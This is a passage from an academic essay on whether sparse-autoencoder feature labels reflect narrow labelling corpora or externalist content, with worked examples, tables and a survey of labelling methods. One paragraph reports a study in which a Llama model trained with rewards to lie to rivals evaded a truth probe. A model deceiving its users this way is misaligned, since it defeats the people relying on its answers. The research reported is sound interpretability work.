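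Some repairs fit this prediction. The online post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* describes the experiment in which an autoencoder trained on conversations captured a chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on web text. Jayabahu cites a similar result by Bürger and colleagues, who found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with sensitivity to negation. Adding negated statements separated the two. In both cases, though, the new data produced a new unit, not only a new label.

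Historical externalists would say that the training environment fixes a unit's content. On this view, a new labelling corpus changes the labeller's evidence but not the unit's content. They also allow that a unit's high value can be an error. If training gave the "spicy food" unit the function of picking out food, its high value on a description of foot pain would be an error, and "spicy food" would still be the right label. More varied labelling data could then make the label worse, because the labeller might treat the unit's errors as part of its content.

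If present use determines what a feature represents, as some externalists hold, the correct label can change while $f$ stays the same. A recipe website and a hospital could have different labels, each correct for its own text, and a label based on the pooled text might be wrong for both.

| | Sampling explanation | Training history fixes content | Present use fixes content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labeller switches to a new corpus | The label may change because the evidence has changed | The evidence changes, but the right label doesn't | The right label changes only if the setting of use does |
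| The unit is active on text that doesn't fit its label | The label is wrong | The label is wrong or the unit has misfired | The label may be right in another setting |
| The labeller adds more varied text | The label should improve | The label should improve if the text resembles the training environment | The label should improve if the text comes from the setting of use |

Some results fit more than one column. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change the script without changing the words. Karne (2026) used this to test the labels of autoencoder features in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Features with labels about meaning missed the same meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as they did within English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. The gap grew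 in later layers, but the labels did not indicate this.

Karne suggests that the labels reflect how features behave on the languages and scripts the model saw most in training. If the sampling explanation is right, a label such as "greetings" should have been "greetings in English". A historical externalist could explain the same missing activations by saying that the feature does represent greetings, and that its failure to activate on a Cyrillic greeting is an error.

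### The argument from unchanged activations

Two copies of a network with the same weights are like Putnam's two Oscars, because they give the same value $f(x)$ for every input $x$ whatever their surroundings. Any test based only on activations takes some inputs and calculates a result from the unit's values,

$$R = T\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)\big),$$

so on the same inputs both copies must give the same $R$, whatever the test $T$ and however many inputs it uses. If the copies differ in content, no activation test could reveal it.

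The recorded label failures are all differences in activation. A unit was active on text its label didn't describe, or inactive on text it did, or a probe ranked new cases in the wrong order. A Twin Earth difference can't produce such a result. Where the network stayed the same, the sampling explanation accounts for the failure, because $f$ had those values before anyone measured them. The failures therefore aren't evidence for externalism, but they aren't evidence against it either, because an externalist can accept all of them.

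This argument has a gap, because most label tests also need a judge to decide which inputs fit the label, and that decision could depend on the surroundings. Suppose someone on Earth writes "The lake is full of water", and someone on Twin Earth writes the same sentence. A unit labelled "water" has the same activation for both. But a judge who knows where each sentence came from could say that only the first is about water, so the label would score worse on Twin Earth even though the activation is the same. Externalism predicts failures of this sort, but in the recorded failures the inputs themselves differed, and nobody gave the same input two verdicts because of where it came from.

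Another objection is that externalism, as Richmond defines it, doesn't need exact duplicates. But his invented visual network is also an example of a narrow sample. Behind the old cornea, the infrared signal $B$ was always zero, so $A/2$ and $A/2 - B$ always had the same value. Someone who bypassed the cornea and stimulated cell B directly would have found the difference before the new cornea evolved. It is still disputed whether $B$ was part of the computation at that stage.

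Richmond distinguishes the facts that determine what a system computes from the evidence researchers should use to find out. Label failures show that the environment matters as evidence, since a different corpus can expose a bad label, but not that the environment helps determine a feature's content.

The two views still have different implications for choosing examples. Richmond argues that if the brain's computations are intrinsic to it, natural stimuli matter only because they may reveal more about its intrinsic features. If the environment partly determines the computations, stimuli that share the relevant features of that environment are more informative. In labelling, a sampling theorist should therefore welcome any sentence, however bizarre, that separates two candidate labels. An externalist could say that the unit's response to such a sentence is a fact about $f$ but has little to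 do with the unit's content.

The argument from unchanged activations also assumes that the weights stay the same, but further training changes them. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to examine what chat training had changed in Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on the activations of two models together. Each feature has one activation and a separate decoder direction for each model. If the base model's direction has almost no length, the feature looks like a concept that chat training introduced.

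Many of these features turned out not to be new. The usual training method can shrink a direction to zero even though the base model makes some use of the concept, or it can leave the concept to other features in the base model. To detect this, Minder and colleagues calculated how strongly a feature's chat direction had to be scaled to fit each model's activations as well as possible. They then compared the two scales,

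$$\nu = \frac{\beta_{\text{base}}}{\beta_{\text{chat}}}.$$

A value near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. A different training method largely avoided the problem and still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. So chat training can add new features as well as change how the model uses old ones.

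Labels can also survive further training. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a feature that predicts errors in code. Its F1 score was 0.821 in the base model and 0.772 after instruction tuning. Since some labels survive and others don't, researchers have to test them again on the further-trained model.

### A wrong label or a misfiring unit

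Suppose a unit labelled "spicy food" is active on 100 passages, 95 about spicy food and five about foot pain. Either the label is too narrow or the unit activated in error five times. This is the disjunction problem, so collecting more passages wouldn't settle which is true.

Landau and Keren think the same problem affects evidence that different models have similar internal states. They also discuss a recent proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows with model size. A researcher looking for a "spicy food" unit therefore has more chances of finding one by accident in a larger model.

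If labellers followed the sampling explanation to its limit, they would add exceptions until the label described $f$ exactly, and no activation could count as an error. But people want short labels, which have exceptions, so someone must decide which inputs matter. Even a label's accuracy is defined only for some population of inputs. The sampling explanation covers how to estimate this accuracy but not which population to choose. A historical externalist would choose the training environment. This is the best reply to the argument from unchanged activations, because a researcher who calls a label "right" has already assumed some population.

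Theories that appeal to history allow for error. In an example from Coelho Mollo and Millière, a neuron whose function is to detect edges makes an error when it fires with no edge present. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* is stricter and requires the mismatch to be a failure within the system's own organisation, not merely in an observer's judgment. Someone who labels a unit "spicy food" and then calls its response to foot pain a mistake hasn't met this condition, because so far the response conflicts only with the label.

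A language model does have a standard of failure that doesn't come from the labeller, namely its prediction error $L$. Researchers could remove a unit's contribution and measure the change,

$$\Delta(x) = L_{\text{without}}(x) - L_{\text{with}}(x).$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the unit helps the model predict the text. Suppose $\Delta$ is positive on passages about spicy food and negative on passages about foot pain. Then the unit is misfiring on foot pain, by the standard used to train the network. If $\Delta$ is positive on both, training would have tended to preserve both responses, and the label "spicy food" is too narrow. The test is limited because removing one unit may have little effect and a response can help by chance, but it does define "misfiring" independently of the label.

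Another option is for labels to describe only what a unit's activity is good evidence of, without appealing to content. Cappelen and Dever consider the view that a stop-sign detector's output is simply evidence of a stop sign, whatever the detector represents. They object that the evidence has to hold up in new cases, and that the training photographs give little reason to expect this. They also suspect that a full theory of reliability would come close to being a theory of content. The first objection is convincing against a claim that the unit is reliable everywhere, but it has less force against a claim about a stated population, because researchers can check that claim with a fresh sample.

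Cappelen and Dever also propose a way to choose between theories of content, which they adapt from Timothy Williamson. In Williamson's example, Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and credits her with qualities she lacks but a stranger in New Zealand happens to have. If interpreters tried to make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible, they would have to say that his "she" refers to the stranger. Williamson thinks they should maximise Alex's knowledge instead. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him, so "she" refers to Bea.

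Cappelen and Dever instead consider the interpreters' knowledge, and would choose the theory of content that maximises it. For the "spicy food" unit, this might favour clinical notes as the reference environment for a hospital and recipes for a cookery site. A sampling theorist would probably recommend the same data, reasoning that people should test a label where they intend to use it.

### Labels that stay tied

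According to the sampling explanation, more varied data will repair a label, but this works only if the data includes inputs on which the candidate labels disagree. If two labels agree throughout the training environment, even all the training text could not distinguish between them.

| Where the two labels agree | Example | What more inputs could show | What training or evolutionary history could show |
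|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the labelling data | "Spicy food" and "anything that burns", among recipes | Which label fits the unit's activity | Possibly which label is right |
| Throughout the environment that shaped the system | "Food" and "small, dark and moving", for the frog's ancestors | How the unit responds elsewhere, but not whether the response is an error | Nothing, because both labels fit |
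| On every possible input | "Water" and "XYZ", for Putnam's duplicates | Nothing | Which label is right, if externalism is true |

The middle row is also a problem for historical externalists. Millikan and Neander agree that the frog's cells respond to pellets but disagree about whether the response is a mistake. Someone who wants only an activation label can choose "small, dark and moving" without deciding whether the response is a mistake.

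Some ambiguities remain even when data are plentiful. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that learned Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Explaining how a circuit works is more ambitious than labelling a unit, so the result applies to labels only by analogy. It is evidence against the idea that enough data will always leave a single explanation, but it doesn't favour externalism, because the networks' surroundings played no part in the ambiguity.

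### Which explanation fits each case

Neuron 221 supports the sampling explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't modify BERT between corpora, so $f$ never changed. BERT had learned from Wikipedia and novels, so a historical externalist could dismiss the label "song titles", which came from Quora, but not "historical events" or "people taking things out of their pockets". An externalist about present use could accept each label in its own corpus, but random directions, which nobody had trained or used for anything, showed the same illusion.

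The ally and rival probe supports it too, because rival trials separate the two labels. A historical externalist would first have to say whether the probe's history or the reward-trained model's counts. The probe's history consists of ally trials, where the labels go together, while the model's also includes rival trials.

Both explanations fit the case of chat-tuned features. Chat training can change the value a feature takes on the same text, so a label could be wrong even if it were based on all existing text, provided the labeller had studied only the base model. Under the sampling explanation, the label can fail because the labeller's evidence was about the base model's function rather than the chat model's. A historical externalist can say that the new training changed the feature's content. Since chat training changed both the weights and the training history, this case can't show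 which explanation is right.

Random networks are the best case for historical externalism. If content requires a training history, the labels that Heap and colleagues obtained for untrained networks are false as claims about representation, however well they predict the activations. Sampling explains only how labels are worded, such as why "trainers" became a label about coaches. However, the autoencoders were trained, so a historical externalist would have to explain why that training doesn't give the features a function.

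### An experiment with matched units

To separate the explanations, researchers would need two networks that each contain a unit computing the same function, but that learned in different environments. Network A could learn from text in which words for burning nearly always concern food, and network B from text in which they nearly always concern pain. The researchers would then look for a unit in each that responds to words for burning, with

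$$f_A(x) = f_B(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Agreement on a sample of text wouldn't show that the units match, because they might differ on other text. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure that uses the networks' weights to detect whether they compute the same function overall, though it works only for tensor-based models. A simpler solution would be to give both networks the same frozen early layers and train only their later layers on different text. Any unit in the frozen layers would then match exactly. But a historical externalist could object that such a unit has only one training history, since only the layers that use it were trained separately.

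The researchers would label both units three times, once from recipes, once from clinic notes and once from a mixture, then score every label on all three corpora. Both explanations predict that the labels and scores will depend on the corpus, not the network. If scores on the same text differed between the two networks, the matching would have failed. This part of the experiment would measure how much label failure the corpora alone can cause.

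Jayabahu's results show why the matching matters. An ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 on a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with rewards to lie, and between 0.985 and 0.998 on one that had only been instructed to lie. The instructed model also lied less reliably, so training history may not explain the difference. In other model families, Jayabahu found pairs in which both models always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals, and there the difference at the answer position disappeared. Jayabahu describes this as a failure to reproduce the difference, not as proof that the two kinds of training are equivalent. Scores from probes that read an earlier token still differed.

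The second part of the experiment would remove the unit and measure $\Delta$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in recipes 90% of words for burning come before a word about food and 10% before a word about pain, and that clinic notes have the reverse proportions. Each network has learned the proportions in its own text, and without the unit it gives the two kinds of word equal probability. If the error is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the kind of word that came next, the average errors are as follows.

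| Network | Test text | Error with the unit | Error without it | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained on recipes | Recipes | 0.325 | 0.693 | +0.368 |
| A, trained on recipes | Clinic notes | 2.083 | 0.693 | −1.390 |
| B, trained on clinic notes | Recipes | 2.083 | 0.693 | −1.390 |
| B, trained on clinic notes | Clinic notes | 0.325 | 0.693 | +0.368 |

The unit is equally active on clinic notes in both networks, but there it misleads A and helps B. A historical externalist would say it misfires in A and works properly in B. Labels based only on activations can't capture this difference, so such a result would show that the sampling explanation doesn't account for all of the representation claim.

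It would not establish externalism, because the later layers of the two networks have different weights, and an internalist could say that the unit's content depends on how those layers use it. Ruling out this explanation would require two networks with all the same weights.

Identical weights don't guarantee identical training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) introduces forging, in which someone replaces a batch of training examples with a different batch that produces the same or a similar change in the weights. For an exact match, the two batches must have the same gradient,

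$$\sum_{x \in \text{batch}_1} \nabla L(x) = \sum_{x \in \text{batch}_2} \nabla L(x),$$

and this must hold at every step of training (for batches of equal size). *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that current methods can't make the gradients similar enough to escape detection. The strict experiment is therefore hard to run with two different bodies of text.

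It is easier to keep the text the same and change what it is about. Two simulated power stations could have computers that write identical logs, where the entry "light on" means that the boiler is too hot in one station and that the pressure is too high in the other. Two networks, each trained on one station's logs, will end up with the same weights if they start with the same weights and read the logs in the same order. Every measurement of the unit for "light on" will then give the same result in both networks.

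A sampling theorist would label both units "light on", while a historical externalist would label one "overheating" and the other "high pressure". No test of the networks could show which theorist is right, but an engineer deciding whether to cool the boiler or open a valve would need to know which station the logs came from.

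## Labels made without activating examples, and labels that name their data

Someone who relies on a feature label often needs to know what data it was based on, because the label may hold only for text like its activating examples. Labelling features without activating examples might avoid this problem, but the several methods researchers have tried all still depend on data somewhere. The alternative is to keep using the labelling data and name them in the label.

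### Reading a feature from its weights

Each autoencoder feature has encoder weights $e_i$, which determine when it is active, and a decoder direction $d_i$. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare both with the vectors that the language model itself uses for tokens. The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds a vector for every token the model can read, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final activations into a score for every possible next token. Two multiplications then give each token an input score and an output score:

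$$s_{\text{in}} = W_E\,e_i, \qquad s_{\text{out}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d_i).$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies just before its output. Tokens with high input scores should activate the feature, and the feature should make tokens with high output scores more likely. For feature 0 in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, the tokens with the highest output scores include "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest", so a labeller could label it "cold" without running the model on any text.

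Most features have no list this clear. Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten output tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominated the scores. On average, 24% of a layer's features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs, which were the medians for one layer of each model. For Gemma-2-9B, the share would have been 50% with cutoffs at the 25th percentile and 10% at the 75th. Features can also pass when their tokens share letters but no obvious meaning, such as "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh".

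Liu and Deng checked that the lists predict real effects by removing semantic features one at a time and measuring the change in the score of each feature's top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, but at most 0.13 when they instead removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. This shows that later layers don't cancel the effect. But the comparison favours the semantic features, because the score measured was always that of the token the semantic feature's own direction promotes most.

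Some of the features without clear lists affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, a role that a list of words can't describe. Removing one of these features typically changed the next layer's attention about 100 times as much as removing a matched feature.

The list depends on the weights and not on the labeller's text, so this method could not have given neuron 221 a different label for each corpus. But the weights depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. When Lim and colleagues refitted a decoder to new text, the features' activations stayed the same but a few of their effects on the output reversed, and a label read from the decoder could change in the same way. Liu and Deng also used activating examples to test the lists, because they removed each feature on the prompt that Neuronpedia recorded as activating it most.

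A token list also lacks context. If the list for the "spicy food" unit began with "burning", "hot" and "sting", it would fit recipes and clinic notes equally well. A list doesn't show how the words fit together either. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

### Describing a feature by its effects

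Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had already used output scores to write labels. In their method VocabProj, GPT-4o mini reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and writes a description. Their other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts from the Pile, each 32 tokens long. It sets the feature to a high value $m$ and averages the change in each token's score over all $N$ positions:

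$$c_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[\ell_v(x_t;\, f = m) - \ell_v(x_t)\big].$$

Here $\ell_v(x_t)$ is the model's score for token $v$ as the next token at position $t$. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones based on activating examples, using features and neurons from four language models. Their input test, which He and colleagues later reused, compares the feature's activation on sentences that fit the label with its activation on neutral sentences. For the output test, the model wrote three sets of texts, one with the feature amplified and two with other random features amplified. A second language model then had to pick the set that matched the label, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

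The ordinary labels generally did better on the input test and the output-based labels on the output test, with gaps as large as 15 to 30 points. Labels that combined all the methods usually did best on both. The gap on the input test was sometimes small. For one group of Gemma-2 features, labels combining the two output methods were only 3.5 points behind the ordinary ones. What a feature promotes is therefore often a good clue to what activates it.

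A feature's effect on the model's output can be a misleading clue to what activates it. One feature was active on sentences about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Only the two descriptions together suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the ordinary and VocabProj labels of 100 features by hand. The two labels were similar for 41 features and described complementary aspects of another 23. The VocabProj label was more general for a further 23, and the labels of the remaining 13 had no clear relation. Labelling a feature by its effects instead of its activating examples partly changes what the label describes, so the two labels can differ without either being wrong.

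Output-based labels are most useful where a corpus offers no examples. In some Gemma-2 autoencoders, up to 29% of the features had never been active on Neuronpedia's text. Researchers call such features dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based descriptions and token lists to construct 1,600 prompts for each of a sample of dead features. Of the features learned from the activations that pass between layers, 62% activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9% of those learned from the output of one part of a layer. Many features had therefore seemed dead only because the corpus lacked text that activates them. For most of the features that activated, a single token after the marker that opens a text was enough. Such a prompt proves that $f$ is not zero everywhere, but it is a poor guide to what the feature does in ordinary writing.

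TokenChange labels still depend on data, through the prompts used to compute them. Suppose that amplifying the "spicy food" unit raises the score of "chilli" by 3, but only in recipes, and the score of "nerve" by 2, but only in clinic notes. With 28 recipe prompts and four clinic prompts of equal length, the average increases are 2.63 for "chilli" and 0.25 for "nerve". With the proportions reversed, they are 0.38 and 1.75, and the label might change from food to pain. Prompts from the Pile are more varied, but they still give an average over one particular mixture of text.

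VocabProj needs no prompts, but it depends on the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can easily describe a feature that no word expresses, such as one that responds to a token's position in the text.

### Training a model to describe directions

A third method has a language model describe the decoder direction itself. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, give the model a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:". At one layer, they add the feature's direction to the activations $h$ of the last few tokens,

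$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert},$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activation vectors at those tokens and $\alpha$ is usually 0.2. The model then completes the sentence with a label. It sees no activating examples, and the direction is the only thing that changes from one feature to the next.

The model learns to do this from Neuronpedia's labels, which another language model wrote from activating examples. Meng and colleagues first checked 200 of one autoencoder's labels by hand. For 155 of the 200 features, the strongest examples showed no coherent pattern, and only 23 of the other 45 had accurate labels. They therefore used a language model to select features with consistent examples and a specific label that matched them. They trained the later layers of Gemma 3 27B on up to 48,000 of the selected labels and tested the model on features it had not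 seen. The table shows how often its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's.

| Labels used in training | Test features selected as for training | Stricter selection | Stricter selection, low-numbered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

Low-numbered features do best, possibly because this autoencoder's training gives them priority. The first 1,500 labels account for most of the improvement, which suggests that the direction already contains much of the information and that training mainly teaches the model to report it. The trained model also worked on a second autoencoder for the same layer, with 56% to 66% agreement, although it was not trained on any of that autoencoder's labels.

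These scores measure agreement with example-based labels, so they can't show that the new labels are free of the old ones' faults. The language model that compared the two labels also counted them as agreeing if one was a special case of the other. "Quoted titles" and "text in quotation marks" would agree by this standard, though the first missed 95% of the unit's activations in novels. The score therefore doesn't penalize the kind of error that a narrow corpus typically causes. All the test features also had a coherent pattern in Neuronpedia's examples, so the results provide little evidence about features whose pattern would be clear only in different text.

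The trained model sometimes gave a better label than the one on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's label for one feature is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the model generated "forever", the token on which the feature was always most active. When Meng and colleagues added the direction for coffee to the direction for love and enthusiasm, the model generated "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the model does more than repeat its training labels.

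### Revising labels against counterexamples

He and colleagues also train a model to describe directions, starting with Neuronpedia's labels. The model then writes several candidate labels for each feature, and a second language model writes texts to fit each one. Each label's score is the highest activation that its texts produce. Further training makes the model favour the best candidate over a plausible one with a lower score. One label began as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and no text written from it activated the feature strongly. After two rounds, the label referred to the building and commissioning of Royal Navy ships, and every text activated the feature strongly. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of texts written from the trained model's labels strongly activated the feature described, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels.

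This approach still depends on labelling data, which a language model now writes on request. Labels that pass testing can still be too narrow.

Counterexamples can also come from real text. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble activating examples but do not activate the feature. They also divide each label into components, so that if a feature responds to several things, each can have its own description. They then revise the label through a branching search. They found that the components and the search improved the labels, and that close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

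For the "spicy food" unit, a close negative might be "season with paprika and parsley". If the unit is inactive on it, a labeller who wrote "seasonings" would have to narrow the label. A search for sentences close to the activating examples would probably miss "burning sensation in both feet", though, because it doesn't resemble a recipe. Close negatives are useful for finding false alarms, but to find omissions, the labeller has to search text that the label excludes for places where the unit is active.

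Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, test features that seem to represent reasoning. They insert tokens into text to see whether the tokens alone activate a feature. They also have a language model write counterexamples, some of which are versions of the reasoning passages that activate the feature most strongly, changed to suppress that activation. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that autoencoders can favour simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. For example, if "therefore" appeared only in the reasoning half of the labelling data, a feature for that word would look like a feature for reasoning.

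Revising a label to account for counterexamples makes it more reliable, but only on the kinds of text the counterexamples came from. If a researcher publishes the revised label without naming those kinds of text, its users still can't tell where it is reliable.

### A label with a row for each kind of text

A researcher could publish a table that gives a description for each kind of text, instead of looking for one description that suits every corpus. Suppose the team with the "spicy food" unit collects 10,000 new passages from each of three sources and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration.

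| Kind of text | Passages that activate the unit | Description | Coverage | Hit rate | Coverage of "spicy food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 400 | Spicy food | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Clinic notes | 150 | Burning pain | 96% | 90% | 2% |
| Fire service reports | 20 | Pain from burns | 90% | 72% | 0% |
| Anything else | Not tested | None | – | – | – |

The last column shows what a single label from the recipes would have hidden. The rows also help to find a better single label. Fire service reports are full of burning buildings, yet the unit is active on only 20 of them, so "anything that burns" is wrong. "Burning sensations, including those from food" might fit all three sources. If its coverage and hit rate matched those of the separate descriptions, it could replace the three tested rows, though the last row should stay.

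A table like this makes the statistical guarantees easier to use because each row shows which source they apply to. However, each row needs enough examples of its own. For a description fixed in advance, the 95% bound on the error in coverage is 0.07 with the 400 activating passages from recipes but 0.30 with the 20 from fire service reports, so the 90% in the fire service row is a very rough estimate.

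Someone also has to choose the rows. Karne's results suggest that language and script may need their own rows, which a team that thinks only about topics would leave out. A new document may fit no row, or it may fit several, as a hospital's advice on cooking with chillies would. More rows allow more accurate descriptions, but a table with a row for every passage would only be a record of $f$, and nobody could use it to predict the unit's activity on new text. A row is worth adding when an existing description fails on a kind of text that people will give the model.

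### How far the table resembles narrow content

Fodor's version of narrow content, a function from contexts to wide contents, has a similar form. The two functions can be written side by side:

$$L(D) = \text{a description of } f \text{ on text of kind } D,$$

$$N(c) = \text{the wide content of the state in environment } c.$$

Both give a definite answer only after someone fills in a blank. Exact duplicates also share both, so the same table is correct for two copies of a network, provided the labellers judge the texts the same way. The table is therefore close to the kind of narrow description that Chalmers thinks may be enough for many purposes.

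However, the rows of the table describe different inputs, so one long description could list them all. The description "water or XYZ" would not work for Twin Earth, because on Putnam's account each Oscar's word "water" refers to only one of the two liquids.

Another difference is that the row to use for the blanks depends on the text the model is reading, so it changes whenever the text does. Wide content usually changes more slowly because it depends on a speaker's history and community. A visitor from Earth still means H₂O by "water" on the first day on Twin Earth, but the clinic row applies as soon as a model goes from reading a recipe to reading a patient's notes.

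Anyone with the model and some recipes can check the table's recipe row, so the objection that Fodor's function is not true or false of anything largely doesn't apply to the table as a claim about activation. But the table doesn't show whether the unit's activity on a clinic note is correct or a mistake, so it leaves open what the unit represents.

In the power station example, a table arranged by kind of text would have a single row, "light on", for the two stations' identical logs. The engineer would need another column for the station, with "overheating" in one entry and "high pressure" in the other, and would have to get those entries from the stations' wiring diagrams.
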